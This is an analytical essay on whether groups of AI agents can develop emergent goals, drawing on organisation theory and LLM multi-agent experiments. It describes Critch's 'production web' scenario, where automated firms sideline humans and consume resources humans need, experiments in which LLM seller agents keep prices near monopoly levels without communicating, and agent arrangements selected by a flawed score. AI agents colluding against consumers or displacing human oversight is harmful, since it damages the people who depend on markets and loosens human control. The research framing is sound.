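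Critch's main example is a fictional "production web". Companies adopt AI software that automates management, and those that hold back lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with one another until they no longer need humans, and eventually they use up resources that humans need to survive. In a second version, companies automate engineering before management. In the first version companies stop using banks, but in a third the banks automate themselves to keep up. All three versions end the same way because faster ways of producing keep displacing slower ones. Critch calls this competitive pressure a control loop, and argues that fixing one company's AI would not be enough unless the pressure also weakened.

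Selection can have this effect without changing what any company wants. Suppose one company reinvests all its profits and grows by 10% a year, while another of the same size pays half its profits to its owners and grows by 5%. After 50 years the first is ten times as large as the second, and the share of their combined profits that is reinvested has risen from 75% to about 96%. Both companies have kept their original policies, but an observer might conclude that the industry had become devoted to growth. If a tax on reinvestment made the second company grow faster, the trend would reverse, because competition favours whichever policy produces the most growth under the current rules.

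It is therefore doubtful that the production web has an emergent goal. Critch writes that each company's objective could loosely be described as maximising production. If so, production is a goal the companies share, but if they produce only to pay their shareholders, it is a means to something else. Competition is compatible with both because it requires companies to produce, whatever their reasons. The case for a goal separate from the companies' own would be stronger if their joint behaviour kept restoring production after it had stopped serving any of them, but the story doesn't describe this happening.

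Critch advises against treating these processes as agents, but offers an informal definition for readers who want to. On this definition, an agent is roughly a process that runs across several "host" agents and tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. This seems too broad, because it would include the group walking to the restaurant, even though the members' shared wish to eat there explains everything the group does.

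### Is an as-if objective a goal?

Traffic passes some of the usual tests for a goal. Mahmassani (2003) notes in *Beyond Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation* that an equilibrium would be rare if no forces tended to restore it after small deviations. Such forces exist on the two roads. If a false radio report sends a tenth of the drivers to the long road, the short road becomes quicker and they return. If the roads change, the traffic moves to the new minimum of Φ. Dennett and Tollefsen judge goals by their predictive value, and by that standard this is evidence worth taking seriously. An engineer can forecast where jams will form after a new bridge is built by minimising Φ, without tracking individual drivers.

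Anyone who, like Okasha, looks for an inner state that represents the goal will not find one, because no driver or traffic light keeps track of Φ. Beckmann and his co-authors noted that equilibria in mechanics are also solutions to problems of this type, which had led to "some speculation about nature's grand design". The marble in the bowl, for instance, settles where its potential energy is lowest.

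Even the predictive test only weakly supports treating Φ as a goal. The assumption that each driver takes the quickest route predicts everything that Φ predicts, and it still works at the junction where the side road gives way and Φ no longer exists. A give-way sign leaves every driver's aims unchanged, so it would be strange if adding one removed a goal of the traffic as a whole. Φ is better understood as a shortcut for calculating the combined result of drivers pursuing their separate goals, which produce a regular traffic pattern without a group goal.

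A system that plans would behave differently, because it could make a detour like Romeo's. Suppose the ten pharmacy agents can use either of two file formats, and each gets a benefit equal to the number of agents using its format, including itself, doubled if the format is the better one. All ten use the worse format and get 10 each. An agent that switched alone would get only 2, although each would get 20 if they all switched. This is also a potential game. The potential is 55 when all ten use the worse format and 110 when all ten use the better one, but the first agent to switch would lower it. Agents that respond only to their own immediate gains therefore stay put, whereas a planner that wanted to maximise the potential would move them all. On the two roads, Φ has only one low point, so watching the traffic there could never show whether the system plans.

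A planner would also have a reason to protect its goal. The toll on the short road replaces one as-if objective with another, and the traffic does nothing to prevent this. Drivers might campaign against the toll because of what it costs them, but they would not be trying to preserve Φ.

A group of AI agents that can talk to one another could change from one kind of system to the other. The agents at the databases might notice their long waits and agree that five of them will use the slow database, which would give them a shared goal of shorter waits. Or one agent might notice that the fast database is nearly always full and write "keep the fast database busy" in the shared file as a description of normal practice. If the others took it as an instruction, the group would have a representation of the pattern that helps to maintain it. An investigator could then make the slow database faster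 and compare whether the agents moved to it with and without that line in the file.

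## How human organisations come to pursue goals nobody chose

Office workers have for centuries turned descriptions of normal practice into instructions, and an AI agent could do the same. Companies, political parties, universities and government departments are the only large groups with a long record that we can search for group goals, whether or not they are agents themselves. Researchers have described several ways an organisation can end up pursuing a goal that nobody chose.

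Most of the evidence comes from case studies. A good one can trace each step from a rule or a promise to its consequences, and a single case can refute a claim that something always happens. But researchers often pick an organisation because something odd happened there, so their cases are a poor guide to how common such events are. They also have difficulty establishing that nobody wanted an outcome, because people hide their aims or misremember them.

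Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for research on decisions in organisations, said in his prize lecture that the economist Edward Mason had questioned whether research inside firms improved on the older picture of a firm as a single entrepreneur. Mason may have been right that it didn't improve price forecasts. But the older picture assumes the firm has a goal, so it can't explain how the firm came to have one.

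### Bargains and constraints

Richard Cyert and James March gave the standard account of bargaining inside firms in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their claim that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They describe a firm as a coalition of people who want different things and never settle on one consistent set of aims. Members win one another's support with money, authority and promises about policy. Gibbons imagines a dean who wins over most of a business school's faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. The promise rewards the dean's supporters and determines what the school will try to do. Promises to different supporters may conflict, and firms often cope by attending to them one at a time, for example by keeping production runs smooth one month and rushing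 through special orders the next.

The space shuttle came out of a bargain like this, although the partners were government agencies. Around 1970 NASA needed allies to get the project funded, so it turned to the Air Force. The Air Force wanted a 60-foot cargo bay and wings that would let the shuttle orbit once over the poles and glide back to its base, which the Earth's rotation would by then have carried more than a thousand miles east. NASA agreed, though some of its engineers preferred a smaller craft with straight wings. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* described this history in its 2003 report.

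Each requirement had a sponsor, so the design was a compromise. After the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, the Air Force went back to rockets for most of its satellites, and no shuttle ever flew over the poles. The large wings were left over from a promise to support a mission nobody was still pursuing, but they stayed because replacing them would have meant building a new spacecraft.

Simon doubted the usefulness of looking for a single goal behind an organisation's decisions. In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), he pointed out that a decision usually has to meet many requirements at once. A farmer's feed mix, for example, must be cheap and contain enough of each nutrient. One could call low cost the goal and nutrition a constraint, or the other way round. Simon thought it more accurate to call the whole set of requirements the goal. In an organisation, different people look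 after different requirements, and they accept the ones that come with their job whether or not they personally care about them.

Cyert and March studied a department store that worked this way. One of its departments had separate targets for sales and for mark-up, the margin between cost and price. Its staff priced ordinary stock by dividing the cost by 0.6 and rounding to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $12 sold for $19.95. A computer model built from such rules predicted 188 of 197 prices to the cent. The staff didn't need to know which price would be most profitable, or even to want the highest profit.

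Separate requirements can also combine into something that looks like a goal. Suppose one pharmacy agent rejects any wholesaler that can't deliver the next day, another rejects any above a price limit, and a third rejects any that won't take back unsold stock. If only Alder passes all three checks, the orders will return to Alder after every disruption, although each agent knows only its own requirement. This is the most promising of the human mechanisms for an emergent goal, because no member holds the complete set of requirements. But the group favours Alder only because it passes the checks. Birch could get orders too if it began to take back unsold stock and then passed all three.

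### Rules and leaders

People in an organisation can keep following rules that no longer serve their purpose. The sociologist Robert Merton explained how this happens in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An office needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly and rewards them with steady promotion and a pension. Over time, they come to treat the rules as absolute. When a case arises that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, the staff apply them anyway, even if this defeats the rules' purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals.

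One of his examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Richard Byrd's expedition over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had travelled on an American ship with an American expedition to a base called Little America. They said they couldn't treat Little America as American soil without intruding on international questions outside their authority.

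Perhaps some of these officials valued correct procedure for its own sake, in which case some members did hold that goal. But an official who only feared a reprimand, or who believed the law allowed no exception, would have made the same ruling, so we can't tell from the published decision alone which motive an official had.

There is less doubt that some members held the goal in the organisations Robert Michels studied. His *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, describes how leaders come to dominate organisations founded on equality. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party. According to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), it was the first socialist party to reach a million members, and Michels belonged to it from 1902 to 1907. The party was a good test because leaders who could take over an organisation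 so committed to democracy could probably take over others.

In the early days, the party's local representatives kept their ordinary jobs and did party work for little or no pay. Many English trade unions chose their delegates by lot or in rotation. As these organisations grew, the work came to require speaking skills and specialist knowledge, so members handed it to paid officials, whom they could no longer supervise closely. The officials now had an income and a social position to lose. In some German towns, party leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to congresses. When the leaders couldn't suppress an independent youth movement, they set up a committee to guide it and gave the young socialists four of the twelve seats.

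Michels thought that this development would make even the most revolutionary party conservative, and he also concluded that organisation turns from a means into an end. The leaders held that end themselves, at least in the sense that they wanted to keep their positions and the party that provided them. The party might therefore pursue a goal that most of its members had not chosen, but the goal would not be emergent.

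A party's leaders can always say that it must survive to carry out its programme. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio, is a better test because it largely achieved its purpose. A vaccine it had helped fund came into use in 1955, and in 1958 the foundation took up birth defects instead of closing. Its survival no longer depended on its original goal, though here too its leaders chose the new purpose openly.

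Michels called his finding an "iron law", which was too strong. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union in which two parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other. This case refutes the law but is compatible with a tendency towards rule by a few.

### Solutions and rewards

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, studied organisations whose preferences are vague and inconsistent, and whose members come and go and don't understand how the organisation works. Universities were their main example. Such an organisation discovers its preferences largely by acting. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision arrive more or less separately, and the outcome depends on which of them happen to come together. A solution may come before the problem,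 as when someone with a computer to sell looks for a use for it.

Cohen and his co-authors built a simulation with ten participants, ten decisions and twenty problems. Participants work on whichever open decision seems closest to completion, and problems move between decisions in a similar way, so people and problems tend to move together. A decision goes through once the participants have put in enough effort to deal with every problem attached to it. Decisions often go through because their problems have moved to another decision, or because none have arrived yet. Across 324 runs, the participants made an average of nine of the ten decisions but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved, although in principle they always had enough total energy to solve them all.

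No participant in the simulation has any preference about what the organisation should do. Someone who read only a list of the organisation's decisions could still think it was following a policy.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) adapted the model to the American government. Supporters of urban public transport first promoted it as a remedy for traffic jams, later as a remedy for pollution and then, during the energy crisis, as a way to save fuel. They had wanted public transport all along and attached it to whichever problem was getting attention. Because the government kept coming back to the same policy for different reasons, an observer might have mistaken the supporters' goal for the government's own.

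Rewards can move an organisation away from what its managers want. Steven Kerr collected examples in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), including an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when underpaid but seldom when overpaid, so new clerks soon learned an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!"

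The managers wanted accuracy, and for the clerks overpaying was at most a way to avoid complaints. A new clerk who copied the others may not have thought about overpaying at all. If the managers had also checked a sample of claims for overpayments, the habit would probably have stopped. The company as a whole was overpaying, but there is no sign that it would then have found another way to do so.

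### Organisations without careers or wages

Engineers and computer scientists have begun to apply organisation theory to AI agents. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) compares a language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, with the limits on human thinking Simon studied. It concludes that the way to make a group of agents reliable is to design its structure rather than train the individual agents. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines an organisation partly by its roles, the model that fills each role, and how the agents coordinate. The task comes from outside the organisation, and the definition leaves out members' pay, careers and loyalty. *OrgAgent* (2026), which organises agents like a company, cautions that research on organisational structure is mainly about humans.

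In *The Free Will of Corporations (and Other Collectives)* (2014), the philosopher Kendy Hess argued that companies can act on commitments of their own. Hess's keynote at the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* workshop in Oxford in July 2025 was titled "Humans in the Noose: Organizational Structure as AI Technology". If a company's structure is already a kind of AI technology, then a group of AI agents replaces only the human parts. How much difference that makes depends on what people contribute to each mechanism.

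| Mechanism | What people contribute | What might be enough among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bargains within a coalition | Conflicting interests | Different owners or instructions, and a record of promises |
| Sets of constraints | Willingness to accept a job's requirements | Separate roles |
| Rules that become ends | Training, pride and hopes of promotion | A written rule without the reason for it |
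| Leaders' interest in survival | Salaries, status and scarce skills | A lead agent that the others depend on and that values the group's survival |
| Solutions that look for problems | Enthusiasm and shifting attention | Tools or precedents that agents keep reusing |
| Misplaced rewards | A desire for pay or approval | Training or selection by an imperfect score |

Bargains like NASA's are most likely between agents that work for different owners. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) contrasts this with a single organisation that configures all its agents and gives them aligned objectives. Even within one organisation, copies of the same model could bargain if one has to cut costs and another has to prevent shortages. Cyert and March expected departments with different responsibilities to slant the information they passed on, and copies with different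 instructions could do the same.

Michels's mechanism looks weaker in a group of copies. Unions stopped choosing delegates by lot because the work came to need special abilities, but any copy can do the lead agent's job as well as any other. UNU's *AI Organizations Without Managers When Hierarchy Becomes Obsolete* argues that organisations needed hierarchies to relay information, which AI can now do. However, a lead agent that has worked on a long job may be hard to replace because it knows things that are not in the shared file. Michels thought the main cause of oligarchy, apart from leaders' self-interest, was that organisations can't do without leaders, and a group of AI agents could have that problem even if none of them earned a salary. This dependence would concentrate decisions in the lead agent, but it would not by itself give any agent a reason to keep the group going.

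Fast turnover could produce Merton's result even without pride or hopes of promotion. In a human office, somebody usually remembers why a rule exists. An AI agent that starts each job afresh may find the rule in the file but not the reason. The rule "Order only from Alder", for example, might date from a week when the other wholesalers were on strike. New agents could keep following it for months, and if they are copies of one another, they will probably all read it the same way, so none is likely to object. Each agent would then hold the goal as an instruction, although nobody chose it as a lasting goal. Adding the date and the reason to the file might be enough to prevent this.

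Written records could also preserve decisions that a garbage-can process produced by accident. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) models a group of agents whose state at each step helps determine its next state. The state includes the group's accumulated memory and the agents' roles and connections. A decision that went through only because no problem was attached to it could therefore become a precedent for agents that had no part in it.

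The same model scores the group, adding points for the quality of its work and its relevance to the mission and subtracting points for time, cost and risk. A language model rates the quality. If engineers keep whichever arrangement of agents scores best, a quirk in its ratings could have the same effect as the insurance company's count of complaints. For example, if it rates long reports more highly, arrangements that produce them will survive, even if every agent is only trying to be accurate. Unlike Kerr's clerks, who had to learn what would keep complaints down, these agents needn't know that there is a score.

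Long reports could still be just a habit. The engineers would have more reason to suspect a goal if the group got round a limit on length by spreading the same findings over several reports, even when this made the reports less accurate.

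## Experiments in which language models settle on shared conventions

Researchers can restart a group of language models a thousand times, which they can't do with NASA or a political party. The simplest such experiments are about conventions, which are choices that members of a group keep making because the others do, such as driving on the left.

### The naming game

The naming game goes back to a 1995 model by the computer scientist Luc Steels, in which members of a group meet in pairs and try to agree on a name for something. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play it. A program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a label from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the labels match and lose 50 if they differ. The only history in each agent's prompt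 is its own last five rounds, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt says that each player wants to maximise its own score, and it doesn't mention that there are more than two players. The program shuffles the list every time, so no label benefits from coming first.

Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten labels came to use a single label, and with three of the four models they did so by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also agreed, as did groups that could choose any letter of the alphabet. The groups choosing letters always settled on A, which is unsurprising because single agents already strongly preferred it.

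The results are more interesting when single agents have no clear preference, as with the letters Q and M:

| Model | Single agents whose first choice was M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 in a group of 48 | 1 in a group of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 in a group of 24 | 0 |
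| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 in a group of 24 | 5 in a group of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 in a group of 24 | 11 in a group of 24 |

Chance could explain all the small departures from 50% in the first column. Yet every Llama 3 group settled on M, even though single agents had leaned very slightly towards Q. The result for Claude is much weaker, because 40 fair coin tosses would split 26 to 14 or more unevenly about 8% of the time.

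The last two columns concern groups that had already agreed on a label. Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always use the other label, and counted how many it took to convert the rest. In an earlier experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough. When language model groups needed committed agents to switch, the number ranged from one agent in 48 to 16 in 24, a majority. The zero in the table means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Even when every agent remembered only successful rounds with Q, the group soon switched to M.

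### How one label wins

Flint Ashery and colleagues looked for the source of the bias by measuring how a Llama 3.1 agent chooses after different histories. After one round its behaviour is simple. If the labels matched, it almost always repeats its choice, and if they didn't, it almost always adopts its partner's label. After two rounds, it no longer treats the labels alike:

| The agent's first two rounds | Chance that it now chooses M | Chance that it chooses Q if Q and M trade places in its history |
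|---|---|---|
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Chose Q against M, then matched on M | 100% | 99.6% |
| Matched on Q, then chose Q against M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Chose Q against M, then M against Q | 54.9% | 15.2% |

An unbiased agent would produce equal percentages in the two columns, but this one gives up Q after a failure more readily than it gives up M. After failing once with each label, it is more likely to choose M, whichever label it started with.

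Suppose that 24 such agents begin with 12 choosing each label, and that all play at the same pace. In the first round, three pairs match on M, three match on Q and six fail to match. The two agents in each failed pair then swap labels, so 12 agents again choose each label in the second round. If the pairs again divide evenly, three agents will have each of the eight histories in the table. On average, 13.5 of the 24 will choose M in the third round.

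That small lead grows, because an agent that chooses M is now more likely to find a match than one that chooses Q, and agents repeat what has worked. More of them therefore remember successes with M, which makes M more common in the next round. Q can gain the same advantage by chance, for instance if 15 of the 24 agents choose it at the start. In all 40 runs with Llama 3.1, however, the agents settled on M.

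Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suggest that the agents may instead just be reproducing the expected outcome, since their training data probably includes descriptions of such games. When Barrie and Törnberg described the set-up to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

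Agents that foresaw group-wide agreement and aimed at it would have a shared goal. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replied, in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, that every model they asked took the game to have only two players. If each agent had stuck with the first label that worked, different pairs would have stuck with different labels and the group would never have agreed. A model's answers about a game are weak evidence of how it plays, but the reply has a better argument, which concerns the label that groups choose. Knowing that coordination games converge might explain why a group agrees, but it wouldn't explain why Llama 3.1 groups abandon Q for M.

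### What changes with group size

Flint Ashery, Baronchelli and other researchers next varied the number of agents in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They used four models and eleven pairs of words with social associations, such as "man" and "woman". They measured an individual preference as the probability that a model assigns to each word when its memory is empty. They then measured the same probabilities for all 1,365 memories an agent could have after up to five rounds. A program can use these probabilities to simulate the agents without running the language model again, and the results closely matched those from real models. The largest simulated groups had a million agents, according to Quadir, who described the study for City St George's, University of London.

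In groups of 24, the group's choice differed from single agents' preference in three ways. Some groups amplified a preference that single agents already had, others reliably favoured one word although single agents were neutral, and the rest reversed the preference. For example, single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of them settled on "gay". The outcome also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents tended towards "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents towards "his".

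Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" was 59.9% with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. A lucky early match can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck mostly averages out in a large one. If agents choose at random, their first choices typically stray from an even split by about 10 percentage points in a group of 24, but by less than 2 in a group of 1,000. In a large group, a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories therefore has time to determine the result.

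The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so testing Llama agents in pairs would have missed it. A few large Llama groups never agreed, for example on "old" or "young".

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. Let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after playing one with memory j. Then

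dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j).

The first term covers agents that replace memory k when they play again, and the second covers agents that acquire it. Agreement is stable if the group returns to it after a few agents deviate. In most cases, either only agreement on the favoured word is stable, or agreement on each word is stable but a group that starts with empty memories settles on the favoured one.

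Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what single agents prefer and what the group chooses. Such a gap needn't conflict with human values. Every group consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. Individual preferences might also be different in a more realistic task. When agents could add a short reason for each choice, the bias still grew with group size, but whether such groups also reverse preferences remains to be tested.

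The results show that asking one agent what it prefers can be a poor guide to what a group of its copies will do. Tests on individuals could still, in principle, reveal the group's preference, because the simulations used only one agent's table of responses. The bias was present in how each agent reacts to experiences it would have only in a group. But testing an agent's response to every possible memory may be impractical. With a memory of ten rounds instead of five, there would be about 1.4 million possible memories, and an agent that reads a shared file has far more.

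### Agreement without rewards

Agents may agree even when they gain nothing from it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z". A program picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others' opinions and prompted it to choose which one to support. The agents had no memory, no points to earn and no instruction to agree. The program also swapped the names of the two opinions at random, so that a bias toward one letter couldn't decide the outcome.

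If N₊ agents hold the first opinion and N₋ hold the second, out of N in total, the balance of opinion is m = (N₊ − N₋)/N. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion approximately followed the same rule,

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

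Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent has a 55% chance of choosing the first opinion. That is less than the 60% who already hold it, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 3, the chance is 77% and the majority tends to grow. The turning point is β = 1. Reaching complete agreement within a reasonable time requires a higher β, roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The same rule describes a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

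In most models, β also fell as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group the researchers tried. More capable models generally agreed in larger groups. The evidence on how long GPT-4 Turbo takes to agree at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so these specific limits are out of date.

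In this experiment, every agent could see the whole group, and the prompt described the others as its friends, so agreement is less surprising than in the naming game, where agents saw only their own rounds. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination but not an ability to work together on complex tasks. The results also don't show a group preference, because either opinion could win.

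### Is a convention a goal?

The naming game rewards a match on M and a match on Q equally, so its instructions give no agent a reason to care which label the group uses. A group that respected its members' indifference, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, couldn't prefer M. If the group does have M as a goal, that goal is emergent in the strong sense. To have M as a goal, the group would have to restore M after a disturbance and find new ways to keep it when the old ones failed.

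The evidence on restoration is mixed. When Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with Q, the Llama 3.1 groups returned to M, but groups of the other three models stayed with Q. Most or all of those three models' groups had chosen M when they started with empty memories.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied disturbances more thoroughly in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine models, including GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects from immigration to pets. Agents often favour one side of a pair, so the rule becomes P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}, where h is the agent's own bias. A bias of 0.2 affects an agent as much as a 60–40 majority would. If β is greater than 1 and the bias is weak enough, a group can get stuck on the side its members lean against. The limit on the size of h is s − artanh(s)/β, where artanh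 is the inverse of tanh and s = √(1 − 1/β), which gives about 0.27 for β = 2. Over 60% of the pairs met both conditions for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% did for GPT-5 mini.

One such pair for Gemma was whether to classify people by the gender they identify with or by biological sex. Groups of 50 that started evenly divided always came to favour gender self-identification. De Marzo and colleagues then added 35 stubborn agents that always supported classification by biological sex, and removed them once the group had switched. The group kept its new opinion, although none of its agents had any memory of the removed ones. When the researchers did the same with renewable energy, they needed 225 stubborn agents, and the group went back to supporting renewables once those agents were gone.

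So the first group kept whichever opinion it currently had, much as a magnet stays magnetised in the direction of the last strong field. If the group had the goal of promoting gender self-identification, it should have tried to return to that position. The second group did return to its earlier position, but its members' own strong bias towards renewable energy explains why. Both cases can therefore be explained without a separate group goal.

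Llama 3.1's return to M is harder to dismiss, because single agents with empty memories show no preference that could explain it. However, each agent chooses based only on its own last few rounds, and its uneven responses to those rounds seem to be enough to bring M back. The game also can't show whether the group would find new ways to keep M, because agents can only choose labels.

A better test would change every agent's expectations at once while leaving the rewards alone. If members choose M only because the others do, they should give it up as soon as they all expect the others to choose Q. Filling all the memories with Q comes close to this test, and by that standard M was only a convention in three of the four models. For the pharmacy agents, the owner could replace a few months of orders from Alder in the shared file with equally satisfactory orders from Birch. If the agents then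 kept ordering from Birch, their attachment to Alder was probably a convention too.

If a group goes back to its old choice, as Llama 3.1 did, the next step would be to have single agents play against a program that always chooses Q. If the agents still drift towards M, their individual habits explain the group's return. If they stay with Q, the interaction between agents must be bringing M back, though this could still be the same kind of feedback that first made M win.

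To look for a goal, researchers would then have to give the agents other ways to act, such as spending points to send a message or to avoid a particular partner. An agent that only wanted points would have no reason to spend them on bringing back M while everyone was already matching on Q. If the group repeatedly did so, and switched to messages when it could no longer avoid partners who used Q, a convention would no longer be enough to explain its behavior.

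## Experiments in which groups of language models compete or divide work

Unlike agents in the naming game, which have no reason to prefer one label to another, sellers have a reason to prefer high prices and a team of consultants has a client to please. If a group of sellers or consultants produces an outcome that nobody asked for, each member may still have wanted that outcome. Experiments that give agents payoffs or roles therefore need evidence about the members' aims as well as the group's behavior.

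### Prices above the competitive level

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in charge of rival firms for 300 rounds. In each round, each agent set a price, then learned its rival's price and its own sales and profit. The agents could not communicate and had instructions to maximise their own firm's long-run profit. They were not told that the rival was a computer program. Each agent also wrote down plans and insights, which it could read in the next round.

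Two prices serve as benchmarks in this market, where each unit costs a firm 1. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price, about 1.93, is what one owner of both firms would charge.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices were above the competitive level with both. One prompt repeated that profit was the main goal, while the other mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Prices were higher with the first prompt, and profits came close to those of a monopolist. Prices also exceeded the competitive level when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2.

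Fish and colleagues call this collusion in a broad sense, which requires only that learning algorithms produce such prices without being designed to. The agents needn't share an aim. To find out whether these agents did, the researchers examined the 88,419 sentences in their plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

They then tested whether such sentences affect prices. They went back to an early round, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its insights and let it choose a price again. On average the price rose by 0.039, or about 5% of a monopolist's margin over cost. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. This shows that the plans influence the agents' prices, because the researchers deleted the insights in both cases and the deletion can't explain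 why prices moved in opposite directions.

If both agents keep their prices high to avoid a price war, they share the goal of high prices, though each pursues it only for its own profit. But fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the agents' sentences mention price wars. Fish and colleagues suggest that agents with the first prompt were already avoiding price wars without writing about it, since the added sentences raised their prices less. But their prices may have risen less because they were already high.

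The agents punished each other's price cuts only mildly. With the first prompt, a 10-cent cut by one agent was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round. With the second prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. Fear of a price war may therefore have done more to keep prices up than actual retaliation.

### Sellers that stop adjusting

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tried a similar market with four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The agents ran on the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning off or set to the minimum. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. The table covers markets in which all four sellers used the same model, except for the last column, which covers every market containing that model. A share of 0% means sellers earned the competitive profit, and 100%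 means they earned the monopoly profit.

| Model | Average final price | Share of the extra monopoly profit | How often agents wrote about cooperating or coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 53% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0.5% |

The behaviour of the Claude and Gemini agents suggests a simpler process than their writing, which could be read as showing that they reasoned their way to a shared goal. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Both prices are above the monopoly level, so the agents arrived at high prices by coming down from even higher ones and stopping. After round 30, Gemini agents changed their price in only 8% of rounds and Claude agents in 3%. When a rival newly undercut them, they cut their own price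 only about one time in five.

In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all the sellers kept their prices at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. They described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had any reason to leave. But by Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 2.00 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have raised its profit from 0.03 to 0.49 per round. Agents pursuing profit, whether their own or the group's, should have discovered this within 200 rounds.

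The GPT agents are the best example of high prices that come from reactions nobody understood, with no goal behind them. Their plans contained a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices but no profit calculations, so prices followed whichever seller had last changed its own. Fourteen of the 20 GPT markets drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and two fell below cost. The drift usually took prices higher than was good for the sellers, and nothing brought them back.

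In mixed markets, the result depended heavily on which models took part. Sellers earned 73% of the extra monopoly profit when two DeepSeek agents faced two Gemini agents, compared with 24% when all four were DeepSeek. The Gemini agents kept prices up but earned less than the DeepSeek agents, which charged about six cents less. With one seller from each company, the share fell to 2%. Allowing for the number of comparisons, most of the differences between mixed and uniform markets could be due to chance, but the evidence for the drop to 2% is stronger.

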